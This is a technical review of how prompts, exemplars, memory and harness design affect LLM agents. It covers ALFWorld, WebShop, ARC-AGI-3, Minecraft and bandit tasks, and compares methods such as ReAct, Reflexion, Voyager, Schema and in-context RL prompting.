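In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argue that ReAct succeeds because the exemplars are similar to the task, and that the interleaved reasoning contributes little. They kept the original setup and changed one aspect of the exemplars at a time. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) added tests with action-only prompts, a later version of GPT-4, and WebShop. The table gives ALFWorld success rates from the 2025 paper. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60.

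| Exemplars in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| No thoughts | 34.3% | 44% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Failed commands added | 43.3% | 47% | 60% | 53.3% |
| Shortest route to the goal | 20.1% | 39.5% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
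| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50% |
| One exemplar from another type of chore | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20% | 60% |
| Both exemplars from another type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

The placebo thoughts were stock phrases about taking a deep breath and working step by step, with no information about the task. For the synonyms, the team changed 36 names in the exemplars, such as "cabinet" to "cupboard", but left the names in the game unchanged.

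Three of the four models did better when all the thoughts came at the start than when they were interleaved with actions. Two of the four did slightly better with placebo thoughts than with real ones. But when both examples came from another type of chore, every model's success rate fell below 7%, even though the types share most of their actions. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the nearest example rather than reasoning about the task.

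The results support their point about exemplars well, although part of the drop in success may come from agents not knowing the commands. The ReAct prompt does not list them, so an agent that has only seen exemplars about putting objects somewhere has to guess the command for heating an egg. The swaps included this case. However, GPT-3.5 Instruct also did poorly when its exemplars contained every command it needed. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it had to put away two objects after seeing exemplars with one. On tasks that involved only putting an object somewhere, its success rate fell from 18% to zero when the exemplars involved heating the object first.

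The results with synonyms are less consistent. Two models did far worse and the other two hardly changed. Some substitutions also changed the meaning, as when "book" became "notebook" and "room" became "livingroom". If an agent copies "cupboard" from an example, the environment will reject its command even if its plan is sound.

The claim that the thoughts hardly matter is weaker. In the table, adding thoughts raised Claude's success rate by 13 points and cut GPT-4's by 43. Placebo thoughts lowered Claude's rate to 30%, well below its rate with real thoughts or with none. With 60 games, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so Claude's gain from thoughts could be noise, but GPT-4's loss almost certainly isn't. Moving the thoughts to the start still leaves the model with a written plan, so that result is evidence against ReAct's arrangement of thoughts,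 but not against writing out reasoning in general.

Some of the low scores may reflect output format more than planning ability. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt because it wrote explanations before its commands, and the harness could not remove them. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a better parser so that they would treat all models alike, but this can make a model look worse at planning than it is. *LEAP & LEAN* (Verma and Bharadwaj, 2025) cites a result of 78% for GPT-4 on ALFWorld with few-shot prompting in another benchmark's setup.

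A bigger problem with the WebShop tests is that no combination of model and prompt in the team's main results exceeded 8%. WebShop's creators got about 10% with a simple rule that searches for the full text of the request and buys the first product listed. When every agent does worse than that rule, we can't learn much from the differences between their prompts.

Thoughts helped PaLM in all six matched comparisons but badly hurt one version of GPT-4. Their effect seems to depend on the model and the harness, and a builder can test this by running the same games with and without them.

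Even when thoughts improve success, they may not describe how the model arrived at its action. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that it is dangerous to treat such text as if it resembled the steps a person takes to solve a problem. Yao and colleagues are more optimistic, noting that people can read thoughts and correct them. In one failed ALFWorld game, a person deleted a false statement from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. This shows that the text of a thought can redirect an agent, at least when the text includes hints, but not whether an agent's unedited thoughts reliably indicate what it will do. In the ALFWorld tests by Verma and colleagues, 40% of the actions that GPT-3.5 Instruct took right after a thought were invalid, as were 80% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

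### Choosing exemplars

These experiments suggest that if a prompt includes exemplars, at least one should be of the same type as the new task. That is easy in ALFWorld, which has six task types, and much harder for an agent that must handle any user request. One solution is to include an exemplar of every type, which Verma and colleagues tried with six exemplars. Success rates stayed close to those with two matching exemplars, at 32% compared with 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50% compared with 57% for Claude. The six-exemplar prompt was too long for GPT-3.5 Instruct. When they varied the position of the matching exemplar, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with it last, right before the new task.

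An exemplar can include mistakes. Adding two failed commands, each followed by "Nothing happens", raised success for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and made little difference to the other two models. Exemplars that went straight to the right cabinet lowered success for every model except GPT-4, probably because they contain no searching for the model to imitate, and in a real game the agent doesn't know where the mug is.

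The harness can also change the exemplars during an episode. In LEAN, a method by Verma and Bharadwaj (who were not involved in the critique), hand-written rules identify the current stage of the task, and the harness includes only the parts of the exemplars and history relevant to that stage. On ALFWorld, LEAN raised success by more than 12 points for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, and by more than 14 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, without extra model calls. On WebShop, Gemma's success rate rose from 4.0% to 25.8% and Gemini's from 21.8% to 35.0%.

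With LEAN, Gemini did better than the original trained WebShop agents and Gemma did slightly worse. The gains fit the finding that models rely heavily on the closest example, but they could also come from the shorter history, since LEAN trims the history as well as the examples. The rules contain a person's knowledge of how the task unfolds, so someone has to rewrite them for each new environment.

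### Prompts for current models

All of these sensitivity tests used models from 2024 or earlier, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length before replying. Exemplars used to show models how to reason in steps, how to act as an agent and which commands to use. Current reasoning models write intermediate steps without exemplars, developers have often already trained them as agents, and the instructions can list the available commands or tools. Current models therefore probably depend less on exemplars.

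The instruction-based prompt in *DeReAct* fits that expectation but doesn't test it. *DeReAct* kept the prompt identical across benchmarks and agent designs so that any difference would come from two added components, a critic and a context manager. Its results can't show whether an exemplar would have helped or whether different wording would have changed the scores. It seems sensible for someone building an agent to start with clear instructions and a full list of commands, and to add an exemplar if the agent keeps getting some convention of the environment wrong.

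Builders have to check for each model whether small changes of wording still matter. In older experiments, Verma and colleagues reversed the order of the sentences inside each thought, and no model's success rate changed by more than about eight points, which could be chance. When the names in the exemplars no longer matched the names in the game, one model lost 26 points. The names of objects and commands are therefore a good place to start checking, and every name in the prompt should match the one the environment uses. A builder who tries several prompts should also pick the best one on one set of games and measure its success on another, because the best of several scores will partly reflect luck.

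## Keeping track of a long task

The mug task is short enough that the harness can give the model the full trajectory at every step. In a long game such as NetHack, the trajectory eventually becomes too long for the model's context, or too expensive to resend, and the harness has to leave something out. If the context no longer includes the observation that a cabinet was empty, the agent may keep opening that cabinet.

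An agent can also lose its earlier reasoning. Many current models write private reasoning before they reply, and some harnesses keep only the reply. At the next step, the context shows that the agent walked to the sink but not why, so the model has to make a new plan from the observations. This takes time, and the new plan may contradict the old one.

To keep track of a long task, an agent can write notes for later steps, keep files, or even write a program that reproduces the environment's rules. The harness can also return earlier reasoning to the model or summarize old material. ARC-AGI-3 is useful for comparing these methods because several teams have run the same models on it with different harnesses.

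### Games without instructions

Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* is a series of at least six levels on a grid of 64 × 64 cells, in up to 16 colors. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. The only information in the official prompt is that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. The first level is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so an agent that forgets what it learned on level 2 will struggle on level 5.

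The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing models through their developers' servers, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made the public games easier, so public and semi-private scores are not comparable.

The score is called relative human action efficiency (RHAE). Ten members of the public try each game, and the human baseline h for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the agent needs a actions, its score for level l is

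S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²).

Later levels count for more. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the score is

E = min(Σ_{l≤k} l, Σ_{l≤k} l · S_l) / Σ_{l≤n} l,

and the final score is the average over all games. Suppose an agent completes four of six levels, matching the human baseline on the first two and taking twice as many actions on the next two. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) / 21, or about 23%, although it completed two-thirds of the levels. Only actions in the game count, so the agent can reason, take notes and run programs at no cost to its score.

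When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on the semi-private games.

### Restoring what the harness threw away

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics, yet it made little progress in these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also cut off the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid takes 4,096 characters at one character per cell, so the context could hold only about 42 grids, while a hard level can take hundreds of actions.

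OpenAI changed two settings, retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning gives the model its earlier private reasoning along with each new observation. Compaction summarizes old material when the context gets too long, instead of cutting it off. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from the play logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The model's often-quoted score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so it is not the baseline for this improvement.

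OpenAI gives scores only for the two settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. OpenAI also sells the service that provides these settings. But ARC Prize's own tests of a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, gave a similar result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the score in each test and the cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

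| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

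The two scores usually compared, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With the Provider Adapter harness, the effort setting makes little difference, and every test cost less than its counterpart with the Standard harness. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

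In the last row, reasoning effort was set to "none", so the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rose by more than 60 points. Much of that increase probably comes from how the harness handles the rest of the conversation rather than from retained reasoning.

### Notes, logs and a supervisor

Even in the Standard harness, Astra kept unusually compact notes. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two colored mechanisms. Other notes recorded coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. ARC Prize had seen similar shorthand from other models but found Astra's more precise. Such notes save space, but the model loses any information it leaves out of them.

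A file can hold the full record if the agent can search it. The PRO-LONG harness stores the history in an external log, and the agent uses code to retrieve the parts it needs. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, used this design to score 99.95% with Claude Opus 5. It cites the PRO-LONG research, which found that this approach used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two more specialized harnesses with similar scores.

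How the agent organizes its notes also matters. NVIDIA reports that structured memory added 11.8 points to the ARC-AGI-3 score of its NOOA agent, compared with notes in ordinary files. But ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry, The Duck, that uses a very simple method. It drops its oldest messages and keeps only the system prompt and recent history. Its developers found that hand-crafted tools made it worse. The Duck beat other entries, but that doesn't show that dropping messages works better than compaction.

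Memory alone may not stop an agent from repeating its past failures. NVIDIA's Agentic Variation Operators (AVO) system was first built to speed up programs that run on graphics chips, and in one project it worked for seven days without a break. It saves earlier attempts, test results and reasoning in persistent memory. To address repetition, it also has a supervisor that watches for stalled progress or repeated cycles and can point the main agent towards a different strategy.

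NVIDIA (2026) then connected AVO to ARC-AGI-3, with Claude Opus 5 as its model. AVO scored 100% on the public games, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. In ARC Prize's evaluation, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the same model scored 30.16% on the harder semi-private set. NVIDIA's headline includes both figures, but its text warns that they do not measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting, agent system and evaluation all differed.

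VISTA, another harness that used Opus 5 on the public games, is a better comparison. It also completed all 183 levels, in 7,542 actions. AVO used about 12% fewer actions, but VISTA's result shows that Opus 5 could complete the games without AVO's particular memory or supervisor.

### Writing a program of the rules

Notes in prose can be wrong, and an agent may carry a false rule from level to level without noticing. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, have the agent write its understanding of the game as a program, which the harness can run and check. The program P takes its own internal state z_t, the current observation o_t and an action a_t, and predicts the next observation:

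(ô_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t).

The internal state holds anything the agent has inferred that the current grid doesn't show. The model's weights stay frozen, and the agent decides when to use each of four operations:

1. It writes or revises P, describing the objects in the game and what each action does to them.
2. The harness replays every recorded action through P and lists the predictions that don't match what happened.
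3. The agent sets a target, and a search procedure tries out sequences of actions inside P until one reaches it. This uses no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the chosen sequence one action at a time. If an observation differs from the prediction, it cancels the remaining actions and reports the mismatch to the agent.

In one game, the agent had not yet modeled an object that changes colors, so P predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. When the agent replayed the history, 138 of P's 139 predictions were correct. After the agent added the missing rule, all 139 were correct, and a search through 795 distinct states found a 15-step route to the end of the level.

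The target in step 3 can be something other than a win. If the agent is unsure of a rule, it can search for a way to reach a situation that would test that rule.

Claude Fable 5 scored about 20% on the public games with ARC Prize's basic harness. It scored 58.7% with Claude Code, a general coding harness that can keep notes and run programs, and 99.2% with Schema. So nearly half of the gain came from ordinary coding tools. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

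| Version of Schema | Score | Example from one game |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% | – |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% | Took 1,219 actions on a level that the complete version finished in 279 |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% | A revision cut agreement with the history from 97.7% to 65.2% |
| No search | 59.2% | Took 233 actions on a level instead of 65 |
| No check during play | 52.4% | Continued for 42 actions after a wrong prediction and ran out of energy |

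Removing the check during play caused the largest drop. In the example, the agent assumed it could reuse refueling stations and went back to an empty one. It had all the evidence it needed to correct the mistake, but without the check it kept following its plan.

The longest test used MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect. GPT-6 Astra, running in Schema, learned early that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had compacted the context at least 20 times, the agent used that rule to plan a 38-action route through an unfamiliar ice maze, and every prediction was correct. At the same number of actions, it had collected 30 gems, compared with 23 for Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Its program had about 2,000 lines after 20,000 actions, while a version that kept its rules in prose had more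 than 6,000 lines of notes.

These results strongly support using programs, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) found smaller benefits. It compared four agents on the 25 public games. The first kept a written description of the rules, and the second also had to maintain a program. The third was prompted to simplify its program, and the fourth also had tools for replaying the history. All four could run code at any time.

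With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a stronger model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than the type of agent. The agent with replay tools always came first, sometimes narrowly, but used considerably more resources. Keeping a program without replay tools did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the agent that kept only a written description did better than the one that also had to keep a program. This fits Schema's results, in which much of the benefit came from checking the program and searching in it.

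Rodionov's text-only agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort in Codex, completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the same model at the same effort won only 15 of the 25 games in plain Codex. Rodionov's instructions to maintain a description of the rules may explain part of the difference, though the two setups also differed in other ways. A strong model may get most of the benefit of a purpose-built simulator from a good prompt and a text file.

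### Crediting the model or the harness

If the same weights can score 63% or 99%, it is not obvious which score describes the model. ARC Prize originally wanted official scores to come from the same minimal setup for every developer. A harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games, and the foundation's early tests with Opus 4.6 showed that a harness built for one game may be useless in another. The foundation also argued that a generally intelligent system should not need special help with each new task.

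OpenAI replies that a minimal setup is not neutral. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them the same way in its products, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests the model in unusual conditions. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responds in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but considers it acceptable if reports state the settings and the cost clearly.

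The article compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first score comes from the public games and the second from the semi-private ones, so we can't tell from them which model is better. ARC Prize now publishes results for both the Standard and the Provider Adapter harness, which seems the right solution. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness is closer to what a customer would get.

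Retained reasoning and compaction can count towards a model's score under Chollet's test. It is less clear whether Schema can. Its basic design also worked on MazeBench and on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, so it is more than a collection of tricks for ARC-AGI-3. But its ARC-AGI-3 scores come only from the public games, which its designers could study. AVO's score has the same limitation, and Opus 5's training data extends to May 2026, two months after the public games appeared. Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private set is better evidence that it can learn new games, because outsiders have not seen that set.

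The benefit of Schema also shrinks as the model reasons more. On DiG-bench, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of 21 games in Schema and 11 in the basic harness. At maximum effort, it won 21 and 19. A strong model can often work out the rules or write its own tools, so it may need less of this structure. But it still can't use an observation that the harness has thrown away, which may be why preserving the context made a large difference even for Astra.

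### 141 hours of Minecraft

ARC-AGI-3's games are short and self-contained, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Minecraft is much more open-ended. In September 2026, the testing company Vals AI streamed GPT-6 Astra playing it for 141 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, the agent got further than any previous AI system. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* describes a team of agents that soon broke that record by finishing the game on its Easy setting. The agents did this by writing 2,783 programs, and they died 605 times.

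Astra's run went well for a long time. IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports that the agent built a partly automatic blaze-rod farm and gathered six blaze rods and three ender pearls. Players need both items to reach the dragon at the end of the game. The agent stored them in an unprotected wooden chest next to the bed that served as its restart point. A creeper, a monster that explodes near players, then destroyed the chest and the bed.

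Although the agent could have started collecting again, it farmed potatoes for hours and stopped exploring, fighting or working towards the dragon. Both outlets describe this as discouragement, but the agent's behavior doesn't show that it felt anything. Forgetting doesn't explain this well either, because the agent kept reminding itself of the loss and telling itself to carry valuable items and never leave them in an unprotected chest. It also mistook sugar cane for creepers, and wrote itself a reminder that the tall green thing ahead was only sugar cane.

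These reminders were sensible, but they all concerned avoiding another loss. Because the context held these warnings and no comparable reminder of the goal, farming may have been the model's most likely next action at every step, though nobody has tested this explanation. A supervisor like AVO's might have noticed the stall and sent the agent back to collecting blaze rods. Viewers of the stream urged the agent to move on, but it kept farming.

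## Learning from experience without changing the weights

The reminders GPT-6 Astra wrote about unprotected chests could help only within the same Minecraft session. An agent can also carry text from one episode to the next, so that each attempt starts with something the last one lacked. If M_k is the text that the harness has stored before episode k, the agent acts according to

π_θ(a | c_t, M_k),

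and after the episode the harness updates the store:

M_(k+1) = U(M_k, τ_k, f_k).

Here τ_k is the trajectory, f_k is the feedback that came with it, and U is the procedure that turns both into new text, usually by calling a language model. The weights θ never change. The stored text can be advice, programs, a record of past attempts or a rewritten prompt.

The most useful notes depend on whether the next episode repeats the same task. If the agent retries the mug task in the same kitchen, the most useful note is "the mug is in cabinet 1", but that doesn't help in any other kitchen. "Look inside closed cabinets" helps in either case. Many of the gains in this literature come from repeated attempts at one task, so they are not comparable with the score of a trained agent that plays each game once.

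### Written lessons and stored programs

Reflexion, which Shinn, Cassano and colleagues introduced in 2023, stores advice from failed attempts. The agent plays an episode with an ordinary ReAct prompt. If it fails, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a few sentences about what went wrong and what to try instead. The harness adds this reflection to the prompt, keeping at most the three latest reflections, and restarts the task.

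The method needs some signal that an episode has failed. ALFWorld reports success, and the team also treated an attempt as hopeless if the agent had repeated an action more than three times with the same result or had taken more than 30 actions. With up to 12 attempts at each game, the agent solved 130 of the 134 unseen ALFWorld games. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts and ended up about 22 points lower, so the reflections account for that difference, and ReAct and the repeated attempts account for the rest of the score. On WebShop, the agent showed no improvement after four attempts, and the team stopped the test. Finding the right product takes varied searches, which the reflections did not produce.

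Voyager, also from 2023, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, stores programs. It plays Minecraft with GPT-4 in a cycle of four steps:

1. GPT-4 looks at a text description of the agent's surroundings and belongings and proposes a task that is slightly beyond what the agent has done so far.
2. The harness finds the five stored programs whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the task, and puts them in the prompt.
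3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The harness runs it, returns error messages and reports from the game, and asks for a revision, for up to four rounds.
4. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the harness adds the program to the library.

Voyager's later programs can call earlier ones, so a routine for making a pickaxe can use the routine for collecting wood. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best of the other prompted agents, which included versions of ReAct and Reflexion. In a new world with its library, it completed all four unfamiliar tasks, while the other agents completed none. Its programs therefore carried over to new situations, whereas ALFWorld retries cannot show whether an agent's learning carries over.

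Voyager depends on rich feedback. It receives the game's state as text, and failed programs return error messages. The check in step 4, which decides what enters the library, was especially important. Without it, the agent found 73% fewer items.

### Showing the model its past attempts and their rewards

If the model blames the wrong action for a failure in its reflection, the harness puts that mistake into every later prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, leave out the diagnosis. Their method, in-context RL prompting, stores each attempt with the numerical rewards it earned, labeled with the word "Reward". The next prompt contains as many of these records as will fit, followed by the task description and a short instruction. The instruction alternates between asking for a response unlike all the earlier ones and asking for the best response the model can give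 based on the highest-rewarded ones. In another version, the model chooses between the two.

Song and colleagues' interactive test was ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which the agent moves between rooms and carries out 30 kinds of science experiment. The agent earns rewards only for completing subgoals, up to a total of 100. With GPT-4.1 mini, in-context RL prompting was about 20% ahead of the other methods after enough attempts, and it stayed ahead at equal cost. One of the other methods, Reflexion, had access to the same rewards when it wrote its reflections.

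The gap was larger on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Within 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 found a correct solution to 90% of the puzzles with in-context RL prompting and 44% with Reflexion. With 50 independent attempts and a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it solved 49%. The rewards came from GPT-4.1 itself, which rated how likely each step was to lead to 24. So the method can work without outside feedback, at least when judging a step is easier than finding a good one.

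Performance fell when the team set every reward to zero, and also when the prompt held only the last three attempts. It did not fall when they dropped the instruction to explore and always asked for the best response. This suggests that performance depends mostly on the rewards and the long record of attempts. Song and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that a model can carry out a form of RL while it reads its context.

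They also report that in-context RL prompting beats Reflexion and Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer, on every open model they tried. In their figures, however, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 83% of one set of competition problems with Self-Refine and 80% with in-context RL prompting. A model that already checks its work at length may gain less from a record of its attempts.

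### Prompted agents against standard RL

The experiments above compare prompting methods with each other. *PARL* (Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger, 2025) instead compares a prompted agent with RL agents on three small games that involve little language. In Blackjack, the agent decides whether to draw another card; in Frozen Lake, it has to cross a grid without falling into a hole; and in Taxi, it has to pick up a passenger and drop them at the right place. The prompted agent used GPT-4o and played 100 episodes, with every state, action and reward added to its prompt. The RL agents were small neural networks trained from scratch for 100,000 episodes with three standard algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C). The table gives average rewards over 100 further episodes.

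| Agent | Blackjack | Frozen Lake | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, full history | 0.20 | 0.66 | −696.6 |
| Prompted, random numbers as rewards | −0.12 | 0 | −807.5 |
| Prompted, no history | −0.07 | 0 | −568.9 |
| PPO | 0.04 | 0.67 | −100 |
| DQN | −0.04 | 0.61 | −100 |
| A2C | −0.02 | 0.62 | −100 |

The prompted agent's lead in Blackjack is probably luck. Each hand scores +1, 0 or −1, so an average over 100 hands has a standard error of about 0.09, and the gap between 0.20 and 0.04 could easily arise by chance. Even with perfect play, a player who can only draw or stop loses slightly on average, so no player could sustain an average of 0.20 over many hands.

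Frozen Lake gives much better evidence of learning. The agent reached the goal about two-thirds of the time with its true history, but never without its history or with false rewards. It matched the RL agents after a thousandth as many episodes. However, the two kinds of agent may not have played under the same settings, which casts doubt on the comparison. The prompted agent's episodes lasted about 6 moves and the RL agents' about 35. In the standard version of the game, the ice is slippery and a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, so short, successful episodes should be rare.

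No agent delivered a passenger in Taxi. The RL agents did learn to drive around without trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place, which carries a 10-point penalty. Judging by its score, about two-thirds of the prompted agent's actions were such attempts, twice as many as random choice would produce. Including its history in the prompt made it perform worse. Each episode lasts 100 steps, so the prompt filled up with failed actions and had no successful example to learn from.

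The format of the state description also affected performance. The games encode a position as a single number, such as 6 for a square on the grid. GPT-4o learned Frozen Lake within about 32 episodes when a script turned this number into words ("row 1, column 2"), but averaged only 0.55 by the end of training when it had to decode the number itself. The table shows results with the script, which contains a person's knowledge of the game.

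Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger noticed that once their agent had found a path across the ice, it kept using it instead of looking for a better one. This is harmless if the path is good, but an agent that settles on a poor option can keep choosing it indefinitely.

### Why a sensible agent can get stuck

The simplest setting for this problem is a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The agent faces several buttons, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. The agent learns only about the button it presses, so it has to divide its presses between exploring, to find out which button is best, and exploiting what it has found.

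Suppose button A gives a reward 40% of the time and button B 60%. A greedy agent tries each once, then always presses the button with the best average so far. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that A gives a reward on its first try and B doesn't, which makes A's average 1 and B's 0. However often A fails afterwards, that first reward keeps its average above zero, so the agent follows its evidence at every step and never presses B again.

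The usual measure of the damage is regret, the reward the agent gives up by not always pressing the best button. In the notation of *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to make models explore more without training, it is

R_T = T · μ* − E[Σ_t μ_(a_t)], with t running from 1 to T,

where μ* is the best button's chance of paying and μ_(a_t) is the chance for the button pressed in round t. Over 100 rounds, the unlucky greedy agent's regret is 60 − (0.4 + 0.6 + 98 × 0.4) = 19.8, and it grows by 0.2 with every further press.

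A standard remedy is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives credit for uncertainty. After t presses in all, n_a of them on button a, the agent presses the button with the highest

average reward of a + √(2 ln t / n_a).

The second term shrinks as the agent presses a button more often and slowly grows for buttons it doesn't press. In the example, UCB would return to B on the seventh press even if A had given a reward every time. Thompson sampling, the other common remedy, draws a plausible value for each button based on what the agent knows and presses the one with the highest draw.

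### Do language models explore?

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt described the game and gave the history of presses and rewards. The researchers varied whether the prompt presented the options as buttons or advertisements, hinted at the need to explore, listed every round or summarized the history by button, and asked for reasoning. They also varied whether the model had to name one button or give a probability for each.

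Most combinations failed the way the greedy agent does. A run counted as a "suffix failure" if the model never pressed the best button in the second half. With the plainest prompt, more than 60% of GPT-4's 500-round runs were suffix failures. With two of the prompts that asked for probabilities, GPT-4 avoided this problem but kept pressing all the buttons about equally often, making no use of what it had learned.

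Only one combination did well. It used GPT-4, a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of each button's press count and average reward. Its suffix failure rate was 3% in 40 runs of 200 rounds each. The rate was 12% when the full list of rounds replaced the summary.

The median run earned slightly more with the full list than with the summary. A run that settles on the best button early loses nothing by never exploring again, and the median does not reflect the minority of runs that settle on a bad one. The runs were also too short, at 100 or 200 rounds, for the losses to show clearly, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues relied on suffix failures rather than reward.

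A harness can compute the summary with simple bookkeeping and no model. This works because the bandit has five options and no other state. In a household game or on a website, the agent rarely faces exactly the same choice twice, so someone has to decide which past situations count as similar before averaging their results. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that more complex settings might require fine-tuning.

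### Knowing, doing and the effect of RL

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of this behavior in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, and then tried to correct it with RL. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried only about 65% of the buttons, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%. They did most of this exploring in the first ten rounds. Without written reasoning, all three models tried about 25%.

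The smallest model also tended to copy repeated actions. When the researchers filled its context with repetitions of one action, it chose that action 96% of the time, whatever the reward, compared with 14% for the largest model. Any method that puts past attempts in the prompt may therefore lead a small model to copy the most frequent action.

The best-known result is that the 27-billion-parameter model often worked out which button to press and then pressed a different one. The researchers asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score, and act on the scores. By their count, it identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet in 58% of all rounds it calculated correctly and then pressed the best button among those it had already tried, while in only 22% it calculated correctly and pressed the button with the highest score. Those two choices can differ only while some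 buttons remain untried, so the gap is largely a failure to try new buttons.

Schmied and colleagues then fine-tuned the two smaller models with RL on a pool of 512 bandits, rewarding the reasoning and actions that earned more, and tested the models on new bandits. Regret fell for both models. The share of buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points after an initial decline. This model also became less likely to copy the most frequent action when that action had appeared only a few times. It still explored less well than UCB.

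According to the paper's abstract, RL also narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, but the main text reports the gap only for the largest model, which the researchers did not fine-tune. A similar test in *PaperGuide* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of such an effect. Its untrained 7-billion-parameter model turned correct reasoning into the correct action 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a version trained to read scientific papers. Both reasoned correctly in fewer than one round in five.

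Other remedies worked better than plain RL. An extra reward for each new button raised the share of buttons that the smallest model tried from 50% to 70%. Supervised fine-tuning on 32,000 episodes played by UCB brought regret close to UCB's own, although few environments have such an expert to imitate. Another remedy needed no training. The harness made the model try every button once before choosing freely. This greatly improved performance, which suggests that these models can use information well and mainly struggle to gather it.

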